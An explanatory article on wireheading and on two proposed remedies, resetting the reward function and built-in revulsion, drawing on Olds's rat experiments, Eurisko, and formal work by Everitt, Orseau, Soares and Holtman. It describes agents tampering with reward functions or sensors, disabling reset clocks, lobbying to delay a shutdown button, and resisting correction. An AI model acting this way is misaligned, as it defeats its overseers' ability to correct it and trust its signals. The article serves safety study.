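# Resetting the Reward Function and Building In Revulsion as Remedies for Wireheading

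## What is wireheading, and which learning agents are prone to it?

Wireheading occurs when a learning agent gets reward by acting on its own reward mechanism instead of doing its task. The term comes from neuroscience, where it referred to rats with wires implanted in their brains. In artificial intelligence, the worry is that a capable enough program trained by reward might learn to tamper with its own scoring because that yields more reward than doing the task.

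James Olds and Peter Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* that a current through certain parts of a rat's brain works as a reward. The discovery was partly luck. According to Olds's 1956 account, reproduced in HedWeb's *James Olds*, one electrode missed its target and landed in a different nerve pathway. Olds gave that rat a mild shock to the brain whenever it went to corner A of a box, and the rat kept going back. By the second day he could steer it to almost any spot with small shocks. He then withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat on a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of both arms. He gave it the shock halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to go there, stopped at that point every time, and never reached the food.

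In the next experiment, a rat could press a lever to stimulate its own brain. After two to five minutes of learning, the first animal pressed about once every five seconds. According to a Macmillan textbook caption, *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, some of Olds's rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, up to 5,000 times an hour. Yampolskiy's 2014 survey, *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, adds that self-stimulation drove out all interest in food, water and sleep and led to early death. The HedWeb account mentions no deaths, and the first rat it describes pressing the lever went to sleep once the current was off.

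### Reward, value and discounting

A reinforcement learner is a program that improves by trial and error. At each step it picks an action, then receives an observation of what happened and a number called the reward. It tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this is appealing because whoever runs the agent only has to give reward in proportion to how satisfied they are with the results, without having to write down what a good result consists of.

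The *reward function* is the part of the agent, or of its training set-up, that turns a state or an observation into that number. The *reward signal* is the stream of numbers that reaches the agent. Normally the signal is the function's output, but something can come between the function and the agent, and several of the cases below depend on this.

A *learned value estimate* differs from both. It is the agent's running guess at how much reward will follow from a given position or action. A chess program that earns reward only at the end of a game still learns to rate an extra queen highly, because games with an extra queen have usually ended in wins.

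Lastly, the *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much later reward counts against reward now. The agent tries to maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps further off counts for about a third as much. If no single reward can exceed 1, the discounted sum of rewards is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. An agent that has fixed its reward at 1 reaches this maximum, while an agent that earns its reward by winning at chess stays well below it, because it can't win on every move.

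### Three routes to the same number

An agent can *edit* its reward function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example. A generally intelligent agent plays chess through a text interface, sending moves as strings and receiving the state of the game and a reward between 0 and 1. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a one-line command that replaces the agent's reward function with one that always returns 1, so every position is worth as much as a win.

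An agent can also leave the reward function alone and change its input, which is called *input tampering*. Everitt and Hutter also illustrate this with a chess agent. It gets 1 for winning and −1 for losing, and it alters its sensors so that they always report the maximum. The agent then receives 1 even if the judge of the game gives −1.

Yampolskiy warns that a machine rewarded by people might raise its reward by manipulating them, psychologically or physically. In his most extreme version, a machine rewarded for making humanity happy alters people until they are content with the world as it already is. He compares this to some students' bribing the teacher instead of learning the material. The bribe leaves the grade book and the marking scheme intact, but the grade no longer measures what the student has learned.

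Researchers define "wireheading" differently. Everitt and colleagues reserve the word for an agent that subverts the evidence or reward coming from outside, and they call the edit in the chess example "hedonistic self-modification". Yampolskiy uses it more widely, for any direct triggering of the reward system. He lists the two remedies discussed here under this wider sense: letting edits lapse after a short time, and giving the agent an aversion to making them. The wider sense is more useful for judging remedies, because locking the reward function doesn't stop an agent from bribing its teacher.

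### Two cases from Eurisko

Yampolskiy's two historical examples of wireheading in machines both come from Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford. Lenat wanted it to make discoveries in many fields and to improve its own methods of discovery. His 1983 paper, *EURISKO*, describes how the program stored its heuristics (rules of thumb for finding new ideas) in the same format as everything else it knew, so that it could rewrite them. Johnson (1984), a journalist, reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that each concept had a slot called Worth, with a maximum of 1000, and a slot that recorded its creator. Worth rose for concepts that proved useful and fell for useless ones.

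In the first case, the program edited its own standard of success. Yampolskiy quotes Lenat, who used to leave Eurisko running overnight and often found it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its rules of judgment so that making no errors counted as highly as making productive new discoveries. A program that does nothing makes no errors, so Eurisko did nothing for the rest of the night.

The second case is a rule that Lenat numbered H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko produced for itself. It quickly reached a Worth of 999, and Lenat could not work out what was so good about it. By watching it closely, he found that whenever a new conjecture got a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Steve Omohundro, whom Yampolskiy quotes on the episode, later called it a "parasite" rule. This is a case of input tampering because H59 falsified the records used for scoring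 and left the scoring method unchanged.

The repair was awkward because Eurisko's rules had full access to its code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He ended up setting aside a small part of the program that the rest could not modify.

Johnson remarks that H59 had in effect learned how to cheat. This is a fair description of the result, but it suggests more cunning than the program had. Eurisko varied its rules and kept the ones that scored well, so a rule that claimed credit for everything was bound to be kept. No part of the system had to understand or plan the trick. These cases are therefore good evidence that wireheading can arise without intention, but they are little help in predicting what an agent that can foresee the edit would do.

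### Three agents and one edit

Everitt and colleagues took up that second question. They consider agents that plan, and give these agents an implausible amount of power. At every step, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the reward function it will have at the next step, which they call a "utility function". The agent can therefore always edit its reward function without giving up anything, even a turn. If some kind of agent refrains under those conditions, a weaker agent of the same kind, with fewer chances to edit, should also be safe.

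Whether an agent refrains from editing its reward function depends on two details of how it calculates future reward. It may score a later step with its present reward function or with the one it will have by then. It may also predict its behaviour at that step from its present policy or from the policy it will follow after the edit.

A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the reward function it will have at that step. An *ignorant* agent uses its current reward function and assumes that it will keep acting as it does now, even if it modifies itself. A *realistic* agent also uses its current reward function, but it predicts how modifying itself would change its behavior.

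This example uses invented numbers for the chess agent and its "return 1" command. In this example, γ is 0.9 and good play earns 0.5 per step on average. An agent that no longer needs to win plays carelessly and earns 0.1 per step by the original standard.

| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects later moves from | Value without the edit | Value with the edit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
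| Hedonistic | the function it will have then | its present way of playing | 5 | 10 | edits |
| Ignorant | its present function | its present way of playing | 5 | 5 | indifferent |
| Realistic | its present function | its way of playing after the edit | 5 | 1.4 | declines |

The hedonistic agent expects a reward of 1 at every step from now on, which gives the maximum value of 10. Everitt and colleagues prove that, in general, always choosing the edit is optimal for such an agent. They note that this holds even if the agent correctly predicts how it will behave afterwards, because its standards will have changed by then too. After the edit, it might in the worst case care only about staying in operation and keeping anyone from changing the function back, but they allow that it might equally be indifferent to a shutdown.

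The ignorant agent may or may not make the edit, depending on how it breaks ties, because the edit doesn't change the sum it calculates. The danger is that it will modify itself by accident. In one example from the literature, a Mars rover runs into a rock and damages its own computer. An ignorant rover would take into account the damage to a wheel, but not that it would think worse from then on. Designers will typically build this kind of agent if they assume that it stands outside its world and that its actions can't change it.

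The realistic agent calculates that using the command would earn 0.5 for the current move, followed by a long run of bad chess. This is worth 1.4 in total, compared with 5 for not using the command, so the agent does not use it. The general proof works step by step, starting from the assumption that the agent now plays as well as possible by its original reward function. Handing control to a successor that would play worse at some point it might actually reach would have a lower value, so the agent does not do it. The same reasoning applies to its successor. Such an agent may need neither remedy, because it has no reason to make the edit.

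The proof, however, assumes that the agent knows which of its actions would modify it, and Everitt and colleagues leave relaxing that assumption to future work. A realistic agent will also resist its designers if they want to correct a mistake in its original reward function. The result covers only edits, so it does not rule out the agent rigging the chess program to report wins that never happened.

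Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau examined that last possibility in 2011. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* imagines a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's senses that the agent can program to alter what it observes. Their reinforcement learner is an idealised one with unlimited computing power, and its reward is part of what it observes, so it can set the box to show a reward of 1 for ever without changing its reward function. Let P be the agent's confidence that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth more than P. Not using it is worth less than P·r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes full reward if there is no box. Using the box is therefore the better choice once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 without using the box will use it by the time it is two-thirds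 sure that the box exists. Ring and Orseau also argue, from a simplified case, that if the world can rewrite the agent's code, this agent's best strategy becomes identical to that of an agent built only to survive, because it needs only to survive to keep receiving the maximum reward. They offer these as arguments rather than full proofs, but the first is hard to fault.

### The learner that repeats what has paid

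Most reinforcement learners that people train are simpler than these three types, and a plain trial-and-error learner fits none of them exactly. It keeps a value estimate for each action in each situation. After acting, it moves that action's estimate towards the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate of what comes next. It then mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. It never uses a present or future reward function to evaluate whether an edit to that function would be good.

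Before such a learner has made the edit, it resembles the ignorant agent, because the edit is just one more untried action. Once it has made the edit by chance and received high rewards, its estimate for that action rises and it makes the edit again. From the outside it now looks hedonistic, and Everitt and colleagues classify reinforcement learning that way in their summary. That seems right for the end result, but their hedonistic agent can work out in advance that the edit is worth 10, whereas the trial-and-error learner first has to make the edit by chance. They also note that standard algorithms of this sort, such as Q-learning and SARSA, do not count as self-modifying in their framework merely because their behaviour changes as they learn.

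Olds's lever-pressing rat illustrates this learner well. It took a few minutes to discover what the lever did, then pressed steadily. When the experimenter cut the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and gave up. Once the power was back on, a single shock it hadn't pressed for got it pressing again. Whether a learner like this wireheads depends on whether it ever tries the edit and whether the edit keeps producing reward.

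## Who suggested resetting and revulsion, and what was each meant to prevent?

Neither remedy has a committed advocate. Revulsion goes back at least to a 2008 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who raised it as a way to stop a machine from improving itself and rejected it in the same paragraph. He treated wireheading as a separate topic. Yampolskiy mentions resetting in his 2014 survey without citing a source, and he also rejects it immediately. The nearest thing to a sincere proposal for either is a message that Curt Welch posted in an online discussion in 2009.

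### Revulsion against self-improvement

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies unless their designers counteract them. He posted the paper on his website in November 2007, and it appeared in a conference volume in February 2008. One of these tendencies is self-improvement. A program that makes its own algorithms more efficient will do better at its goal from then on, so almost any goal gives it a reason to rewrite its code.

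A designer alarmed by this might try to keep the system away from its machine code. Omohundro (2008) also considers restraining the system from the inside, by giving it a "revulsion" to changing that code. In a March 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he described the system feeling nauseous when it thinks about editing its source code.

Omohundro rejected both approaches. He wrote that a revulsion "just alters the landscape within which the system makes its choices". Improving itself would still help the system reach its goals, so it would look for a way to do so without setting off the revulsion, for example by having another program do the work. In the paper, he allowed that internal restrictions might work if designers formulated them extremely carefully. But in the talk, he called it "a hopeless task" to keep such systems from improving themselves, and recommended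 accepting that they will and making sure that they behave well when they do.

Later in the same talk, Omohundro discussed wireheading, and his remedy was to state the goal properly rather than to build in revulsion. He imagined a chess robot with a register that counts its wins. If the robot's goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can raise the number without playing chess, but doing so gains it nothing if its goal is to win actual games. He also expected almost all advanced systems to protect their utility functions from modification, so he had no reason to recommend a special aversion to modifying them.

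### From self-improvement to goals

The idea moved closer to wireheading in May 2009, when Tim Tyler, who made videos about machine intelligence, started a discussion on Usenet, an early network of internet forums. His opening message, *Ben G on reinforcement-learning and the wirehead problem* (Tyler, 2009), disputed a blog post by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Goertzel had described a reward-seeking system as one that plans for a future it will consider good once it gets there, which is essentially the hedonistic agent, and had criticised such systems as prone to wireheading. Tyler replied that a system can learn from reward without ever concluding that reward is its goal.

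Welch suggested that designers make wireheading difficult, teach the robot that modifying itself is bad, and put very strong pain sensors on the parts it should leave alone. His reasoning fits a plain trial-and-error learner, which becomes addicted only after it has experienced wireheading. If opening its own processor box hurts enough, the robot never gets as far as wireheading, so the behaviour is never rewarded. He pointed out that pain already discourages most people from cutting themselves open, and thought the same technique could work in robots.

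Welch's proposal was sincere, but he meant it only for machines that don't know how they work. He conceded that a robot that understood what it was could avoid the pain by building a machine to make the modification. He expected any AI with that understanding, and the physical means, to wirehead itself.

Tyler thought even this was too hopeful. He answered that pain sensors would "never work properly" because the agent would disable them or hire another agent to do so. He preferred to build a machine with an unshakeable belief that its purpose was something else, such as collecting gold, so that it would regard wireheading as a way of failing to collect gold.

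Tyler makes the same objection in his essay *The Wirehead Problem*, this time using the word "revulsion". The essay is undated and reads like a video script. Yampolskiy dates it to 2011, but the Usenet exchange shows that Tyler was already making the argument two years earlier. Tyler may well have taken the word from Omohundro, since the essay includes a clip of Omohundro speaking.

Tyler's essay is about a superintelligence that can inspect and change all of its own workings. To keep it from wireheading, he says, it must judge any change to its goal system by its current goals, and those goals must accurately describe what its designers want. Under "Failure modes" he lists approaches he finds unpromising, including walling off the utility function and making the agent feel revulsion when it thinks about modifying its goal system. He dismisses revulsion in two sentences, on the grounds that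 the agent could hire a third party to make the change.

Tyler says most of the difficulty lies in the second condition. He imagines a superintelligence that has to cool the planet and gets thermometers to measure its progress. It may notice that the easiest way to lower the readings is to put the thermometers in liquid nitrogen. Because this is input tampering, a revulsion against modifying the goal system would not prevent it.

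Applying the idea to goals instead of self-improvement also weakens the objection more than Tyler acknowledges. Omohundro's version depends on the system wanting the change, and a system would still want better code despite the revulsion because better code helps with almost any goal. A realistic agent has no such motive to edit its reward function, so it would not get anyone else to do it. Revulsion at most redirects a motive that the agent already has, whereas Tyler writes that it "just creates motivation" to bring in a third party. His objection does hold for a hedonistic agent, or for a learner that has discovered how much reward the edit brings.

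### Yampolskiy's list of nine

Yampolskiy set out to list all the proposed solutions he could find, including ones he thought poor. He ended up with nine.

| Remedy | How it would work | Yampolskiy's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccessible reward function | Designers hide, encrypt or hardwire the function | A superintelligent system would get past the lock |
| Resetting | Edits lapse and the original function returns | The agent can make one temporary edit after another |
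| Revulsion | The agent avoids trying to edit the function | Much the same as for an inaccessible function |
| Utility indifference | Designers adjust the function so that the agent doesn't care whether its goals change | Indirect actions and third parties could bypass it |
| External controls | Laws, or other machines in a network, police the agent | Rules probably won't work well on machines, though a network might |
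| Evolutionary competition | Machines that wirehead stagnate and lose out to those that don't | A single dominant superintelligence would have no competitors |
| Learned reward function | The agent weighs many possible functions and learns which fit the world best | It may learn to value the wrong thing |
| Function bound to the real world | The function rewards a state of the world instead of a stand-in for it | It isn't obvious how to do this |
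| Rational agents decline | The agent foresees that the edit would harm its present goals | Even a rare mistake could be enough |

He devotes most of his discussion to the last of these, about two pages, and writes only three sentences on resetting and two on revulsion. He cites only Tyler's essay for revulsion, saying that "some have discussed" the possibility, which is accurate but could make readers think Tyler favoured it. Yampolskiy cites Omohundro's paper several times on other matters but doesn't connect it with revulsion.

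Resetting is harder to trace because Yampolskiy cites nobody for it. The closest forerunner is again Welch, who in the 2009 discussion imagined a society in which almost no one knows that wireheading is possible except a few AI engineers. These engineers are themselves AIs, and they tend to wirehead themselves and constantly need their brains reset. Unlike Yampolskiy's remedy, this requires someone to intervene, and it resets the whole brain instead of only the reward function. Yampolskiy cites a later comment by Welch on another subject, but nothing links Welch's 2009 remark to the entry on resetting.

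Another possible source is a 2011 thread on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence, which Yampolskiy lists under the name Mahoney and the title "The wirehead problem – Candidate solutions?". The title suggests that the thread discussed remedies, but Yampolskiy cites it only for the point that a system might get stuck repeating some simple action that brings an immediate reward. It is unclear whether anyone in the thread proposed resetting.

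No new support for resetting turns up after the survey. Yampolskiy (2015) reworked the paper as a chapter of *Artificial Superintelligence* with a very similar opening, but this doesn't add a second advocate. Nobody appears to have seriously argued for resetting, or to have built an agent whose reward function resets to prevent wireheading, though an obscure forum post could still prove this wrong.

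The rejections deserve less weight because neither idea had defenders. Omohundro, Tyler and Yampolskiy each dismissed a version sketched in a sentence or two before moving on to a topic that interested them more. None of them asked how long an edit should stay in force before a reset, or how strong a revulsion would have to be. Their objections may still be right, but they address only the weakest versions of the two ideas.

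### What each remedy would prevent

Resetting is meant to keep an agent's change to its reward function from becoming permanent. The agent can change the function and act on the new version, but the original returns after a short time or after a fixed number of computational steps or decisions. With a reset every ten minutes, the program Eurisko would have gone back to work instead of sitting idle overnight, at least until it found the same change to its rules again.

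Yampolskiy calls resetting a more lenient variant of the inaccessible reward function. It is a variant because a part of the system that the agent can't touch has to keep the original function and restore it. He doesn't explain what the leniency is for, but temporary access may be meant to ease two problems he sees with a fully locked function. A system without access to its reward function may be less capable than one with access, and a system that realises its designers have deliberately shut it out may try to influence them by any means necessary.

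Revulsion is meant to stop the agent from ever editing its reward function, but if it fails even once, nothing in the remedy restores the original function. The two remedies could therefore work together, with revulsion making edits rare and resetting limiting the damage from any that still happen. None of these writers considers the combination.

The two remedies would also treat a useful edit differently. In his talk, Omohundro mentions a case in which an agent has a good reason to change its own goals. It might add a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating would hurt the agent itself, and show this to a rival as a deterrent. An agent with a revulsion against such changes wouldn't make this edit. An agent with a resetting reward function could, but the threat would end when the reset undid the edit, and a rival who knew about the reset could wait until then.

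As their critics describe them, both remedies cover only part of wireheading. Omohundro writes of an aversion to changing machine code, Tyler of an aversion to modifying the goal system, and Yampolskiy of an aversion to modifying the reward function. Of the eight dangerous scenarios in Yampolskiy's survey, only two are plainly edits to the reward function: a machine swaps a difficult goal for an easy one, or it raises the points it gets for the same action from one to ten, a hundred or a million. In another scenario, a system learns to simulate the press of its own reward button, which leaves the function intact.

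Olds's rat was in the same position as that last system. Pressing the lever triggered the reward directly, without changing what the rat's brain counted as rewarding, so an aversion to editing the reward function would not have kept the rat from the lever. That would take a broader aversion, to self-stimulation itself. Welch's pain sensors come closest to this, because they would protect the robot's hardware against any interference.

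## Does resetting the reward function stop wireheading?

Resetting limits how long an edit to the reward function lasts, but it doesn't stop an agent from making another one. Whether another edit is worthwhile depends on the time between resets, the effort the edit takes, and how much more reward the edited function gives than the task. Under some conditions, the agent gets more reward by doing the task. But an agent that plans ahead could instead prevent the reset. Designers can rule this out only by keeping some part of the system out of the agent's reach, which is the same problem they faced without resets.

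### Edit, window, reset

During the *window*, the time between the edit and the reset, the agent collects reward from the edited function and learns from that reward. With a window of ten moves, the chess agent that sends the "return 1" command would get 1 for each of its next ten moves, however badly it played. After the reset, it would have to win games again to get reward.

One of Yampolskiy's options is to measure the window in time, but a hardware upgrade would then let the agent take more steps in the same window. Counting decisions avoids this, although an agent that can start a long program with a single decision may still get a lot done in ten decisions.

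Designers also have to decide when the countdown starts. A fixed clock could restore the original function every hundred steps, say, whether or not anything has changed it. This is simple because no program has to detect the edit, but how long an edit lasts then depends on when it is made. An accidental edit at a random moment would last about fifty steps on average, while an agent that knew the schedule would make its edit just after a reset, so that it lasted almost a hundred.

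A timer that starts when the agent edits its reward function gives every edit the same amount of time before the reset. It needs a program that detects edits, for example by comparing the function in use with a clean copy at every step. The countdown must also start at the first change to the original function. If every new edit restarted it, the agent could prevent the reset indefinitely by making a trivial change every few steps.

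The simplest reset restores only the reward function, so it doesn't undo input tampering. If the chess agent has altered its sensors to always report the maximum, the restored function receives the same false input and rewards the agent again. The false credits that rule H59 gave itself in Eurisko would also have survived this reset. A broader reset could restore sensor software, stored records or what the agent has learned, but it would undo legitimate changes too.

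Finally, if the agent can write to the memory that holds the clean copy and the clock, it can stop the clock. It can also overwrite the clean copy with its edited function, in which case the reset makes the edit permanent.

### Stringing edits together

Yampolskiy objects that the agent can make one temporary edit after another. This objection holds at least when the agent loses nothing by editing, as in the 2016 model by Everitt and colleagues. The policy they prove optimal for a hedonistic agent makes the same edit at every step, even though once would be enough, so even a reset after every step would leave its rewards unchanged.

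Most real edits would take some time. The formula and figures below are only an illustration and do not come from the literature. Suppose that the task pays 1 per step and that making an edit takes c steps, during which the agent earns nothing. The edited function then pays R per step for k steps, until the reset. An agent that keeps doing this earns kR in every c + k steps, whereas working would have earned it c + k. Repeating the edit therefore pays when

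k(R − 1) > c

The left side is the extra reward from one window, and the right side is the task reward the agent gives up to make the edit.

*Universal agents and utility functions*, a Less Wrong post by Heinisch, gives a more general condition for a permanent edit. Her hedonistic agent, "Agent 2", accepts an offer of maximal utility forever if the later gain exceeds what it loses now, as measured by its current utility function. A reset limits the later gain to k steps, but then lets the agent take the same offer again.

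| Steps to make the edit (c) | Window (k) | Edited reward per step (R) | Average reward per step | Better than working? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 5.00 | yes |
| 20 | 2 | 10 | 0.91 | no |
| 20 | 3 | 10 | 1.30 | yes |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 3.33 | yes |
| 20 | 10 | 2 | 0.67 | no |

Shortening the window can't solve the problem alone. The window must be at least one step long, and if an edit takes one step and then yields a reward of 10 per step, even that window gives the agent five times the reward it would get by working. If the edit takes 20 steps instead, the window can be at most two steps long. To set the window correctly, designers would need to know quite accurately how many steps an edit takes and how much reward it yields, and they are unlikely to know either for an edit they haven't thought of.

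Making edits difficult helps only if they stay difficult after the first one. The chess agent might take 20 steps to find the bug in the text interface, but after that, sending the command takes only one. With a window of two steps, the first edit isn't worthwhile, but every later one brings the average to 6.67. A hedonistic agent that looks far enough ahead will accept the initial loss. So c has to be measured for the easiest repeat edit. Designers could keep it high by, for example, changing the password after each reset or penalizing each edit.

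The other two measures are impractical without a cap on R. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, includes a grid with a tile that lets the agent alter its sensors so that every reward reads as the largest whole number JavaScript can safely handle, about 10¹⁶. The tile tampers with the agent's input rather than editing its reward function, but an edit could set the same number. With a one-step window, the edit would then have to take about 10¹⁶ steps before working became the better choice, or roughly three centuries at a million steps per second.

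With a cap, the agent has less to gain from tampering the closer its task reward already is to the cap. If the task gives an average reward of w per step, the condition becomes k(R − w) > cw. The chess agent gets 0.5 per step and can't get more than 1, so it gains from repeated edits only if the window is longer than the time an edit takes. An agent with a harder task that gives 0.1 per step gains as soon as the window is longer than a ninth of that time. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) points out that an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum in every state has no reason to tamper with it. A cap therefore works best for easy tasks, although people mostly want capable agents for hard ones.

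The cap also has to act on the signal between the reward function and the learner, at a point the agent can't change. If the cap were part of the reward function, the agent could remove it in the same edit. Even a cap doesn't guarantee good behaviour in practice. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports that learning agents wireheaded a signal with a provably capped total, even though solving the task would have given them more reward.

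The formula counts later reward at full value. Discounting makes the edit less attractive because the agent must spend time on it before receiving the extra reward. If an edit takes 20 steps and then yields a reward of 10 per step, repeating it is worthwhile once the window reaches 3 steps, either without discounting or with γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.9, the window must be at least 16 steps. An agent that discounts heavily is easier to keep at work, but it will also be bad at any task whose reward comes much later.

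Another measure would be to block all edits for d steps after each reset. This doesn't change the break-even point, because the agent earns 1 per step during the lockout whether or not it made an edit before, so d cancels out. But the lockout does reduce the share of time the agent spends off its task. With c = 1, k = 1, R = 10 and a lockout of 98 steps, the agent still makes the edit at every opportunity, but it spends 98 steps in every hundred on its task. However, designers who can make the reward function inaccessible for 98 steps out of a hundred could presumably do so for all hundred.

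### What the agent has learned by then

Resetting the reward function doesn't undo what the agent learned while the edited one was in force. A planning agent may not be much affected, because it can recalculate the value of its options from the restored function. A trial-and-error learner acts on stored estimates of value, which change only with experience.

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the rule by which Q-learning, a standard algorithm of this kind, updates its estimates:

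new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next situation)

The step size α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. The learner uses its estimate for the next situation, which researchers call *bootstrapping* because it bases one guess on another.

Suppose the edited function gives a reward of 10 for pressing a button, and the learner has pressed it often enough to value a press at 10. It values a step of its real task at 1. For simplicity, ignore bootstrapping and set α to 0.1. After the reset, a press gives no reward, so each further press multiplies the estimate by 0.9. The estimate is still 1.09 after 21 presses and falls to 0.98 after the 22nd. A learner that picks the action with the highest estimate therefore returns to its real task only after 22 presses.

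Bootstrapping makes this much slower. With γ = 0.9, a learner that expects to keep pressing for a reward of 10 per step values a press at 100, and one that expects to keep working values its task at 10. After the reset, the reward is zero, but the update rule still adds the estimated value of pressing again next time, so each press lowers the estimate by only 1%. If the estimate for the task stays at 10, the learner makes 230 unrewarded presses before trying the task again. Random exploration would shorten this somewhat, since most learners occasionally try an action they don't rate highest.

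A short window does help here, because it limits how much the agent learns from the edit. In the version without bootstrapping, two rewarded presses raise the estimate from zero to 1.9, five raise it to 4.1 and ten to 6.5. Unlearning then takes 7, 14 and 18 presses. Even after only two rewarded presses, then, the agent wastes seven more once the function is back to normal, about as many as Olds's rat made before it gave up.

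Resetting the reward function can make an agent unlearn wireheading only if editing the function permanently stops producing reward. If the agent can simply make the edit again, it won't unlearn the behavior, because the edit produces reward every time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warns that an agent that has found an easy way to get high reward by hacking its reward function won't be inclined to stop. A reset removes the reward, but the inclination fades only if the agent keeps trying the edit and getting no reward.

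Designers could therefore save the learned values along with the reward function and restore both. With a timer that starts at each edit, the obvious moment to save the values is just before the edit, so the system must detect the edit before it takes effect. With a fixed clock, the last saved version may be a hundred steps old, and restoring it discards whatever the agent has since learned from the unedited reward function. Resetting the values every hundred steps, whether or not an edit has occurred, would prevent the agent from learning anything that takes longer than a hundred steps.

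A less wasteful method would be to record what the agent did and what happened, rescore the record with the original reward function, and let the agent learn from the corrected rewards. This would work for algorithms such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions chosen by a different policy. It would also teach the agent that the edit achieved nothing. A plain rollback would make the agent forget the edit, so it may stumble on it again. But the record has to be accurate, so it would also need protection from the agent.

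### Would the agent let the reset happen?

So far the agent has left the clock alone. With a 20-step edit and a two-step window, repeating the edit earned less than working. Suppose the agent could also disable the clock permanently by spending another 100 steps. It would give up 120 steps of task reward and then earn 9 extra per step for as long as it ran, so it would be ahead after 14 steps. Disabling the clock makes k in the formula unlimited, so a short window no longer makes working the better choice. A short window doesn't put the agent under time pressure either, because a hedonistic agent can foresee all this and disable the clock before it makes the edit.

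Not every agent has a motive to prevent the reset. If an accident has left a realistic agent with a function that rewards collecting rocks, it has a reason to prevent the reset, because afterwards it would no longer collect them. If the accident has left it with "return 1", it has no such reason, because by that standard the future is worth just as much after a reset. An ignorant agent won't resist either, because it doesn't foresee that the reset would change its behaviour. A trial-and-error learner would learn to resist only if it stopped the clock by chance and then found that the high rewards continued. A short window gives some protection against this, because it leaves the learner little time to make the discovery.

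The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues describes something close to a reset. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a grid. Two parameters, one for each kind of object, determine whether the agent gains or loses a point, and it can flip either one by stepping on the corresponding tile. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Stepping on a tile that represents the user sets both parameters to the values the designers intended.

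An ordinary reward-maximising agent edits its reward function so that rocks and diamonds are each worth a point, then collects both. A realistic agent avoids the parameter tiles, but it also avoids the user's tile and keeps collecting rocks. Only an ignorant agent neither seeks nor avoids these tiles, and it gathers diamonds once the user has corrected it. These results describe agents that act optimally in a toy world, where the agent has to walk to the user's tile to be corrected, whereas a scheduled reset would happen wherever the agent was. They still show that an agent can have no incentive to edit its reward function and yet resist correction by someone else.

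### Paying the agent not to mind

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes this problem in general form. It calls an agent *corrigible* if the agent cooperates when its programmers try to correct it or switch it off. Most agents that maximise some function have a reason not to cooperate, even if they know that their programmers intended something else. An agent with an edited reward function likewise has a reason not to cooperate with the reset.

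Designers could respond by penalising the agent for interfering with the clock. Soares and colleagues consider similar penalties for blocking a shutdown button and reject them. The agent still wants to avoid the shutdown, so a penalty gives it a reason to search for a method the penalty doesn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They would rather remove the motive, and think it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot".

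They examine a scheme meant to remove the motive by making the agent indifferent to the button. If someone presses it, the agent receives a correction equal to what it expected to get without the press minus what it expects after the press. The agent then expects the same total in both cases, so it won't give up anything to prevent or cause the press.

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated a scheme of this kind. His agent runs a car factory for 25 steps and gets 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. Unless lobbying delays them, people press a button at the end of the sixth step that changes the value of a petrol car to −2. In any step, the agent can make nine cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for a delay. Without a correction, the agent gave up cars to lobby. When each act of lobbying delayed the press by five steps,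 it lobbied in every fifth step and the button was never pressed. With the correction, it made petrol cars for six steps, did no lobbying, and switched to electric cars after the press.

This closely parallels an agent that spends effort on delaying a reset. It is also good evidence that a correction can remove the motive to delay, at least in a small world where the simulated agent predicts everything perfectly. Holtman found that adjusting the rewards by hand would also remove the motive, but only at one exact value. The lobbying stopped when an electric car was worth 2 points after the press, but at 2.5 points the agent lobbied for an earlier press.

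Applied to resetting, though, the correction would encourage hedonistic agents, which most need it, to make the edit. When the window ends, it would have to give such an agent all the extra reward that the edit would have brought if it had lasted for ever. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of 10 and 1, that is a single reward of 90. The agent would then have no reason to stop the clock, but it would value a temporary edit as highly as a permanent one, so the short window would no longer discourage it from making the edit. The correction makes sense only for agents that wouldn't choose the edit and have ended up with one by accident.

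Soares and colleagues also found two faults in their own version. First, their agent won't give up even the smallest amount of reward to make sure that the machines and programs it builds respond to the button. An agent indifferent to resets in the same way would have no reason to build a reset into its successors. Second, the agent can gain by arranging when the button is pressed. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, which is worth 5 on average. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the only outcome left without a press is heads, so it values the arrangement at 10. Holtman reports that his design avoids both faults, but his proof applies only to worlds without forces strong enough to break the safety features.

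### Interrupting an agent without teaching it to resist

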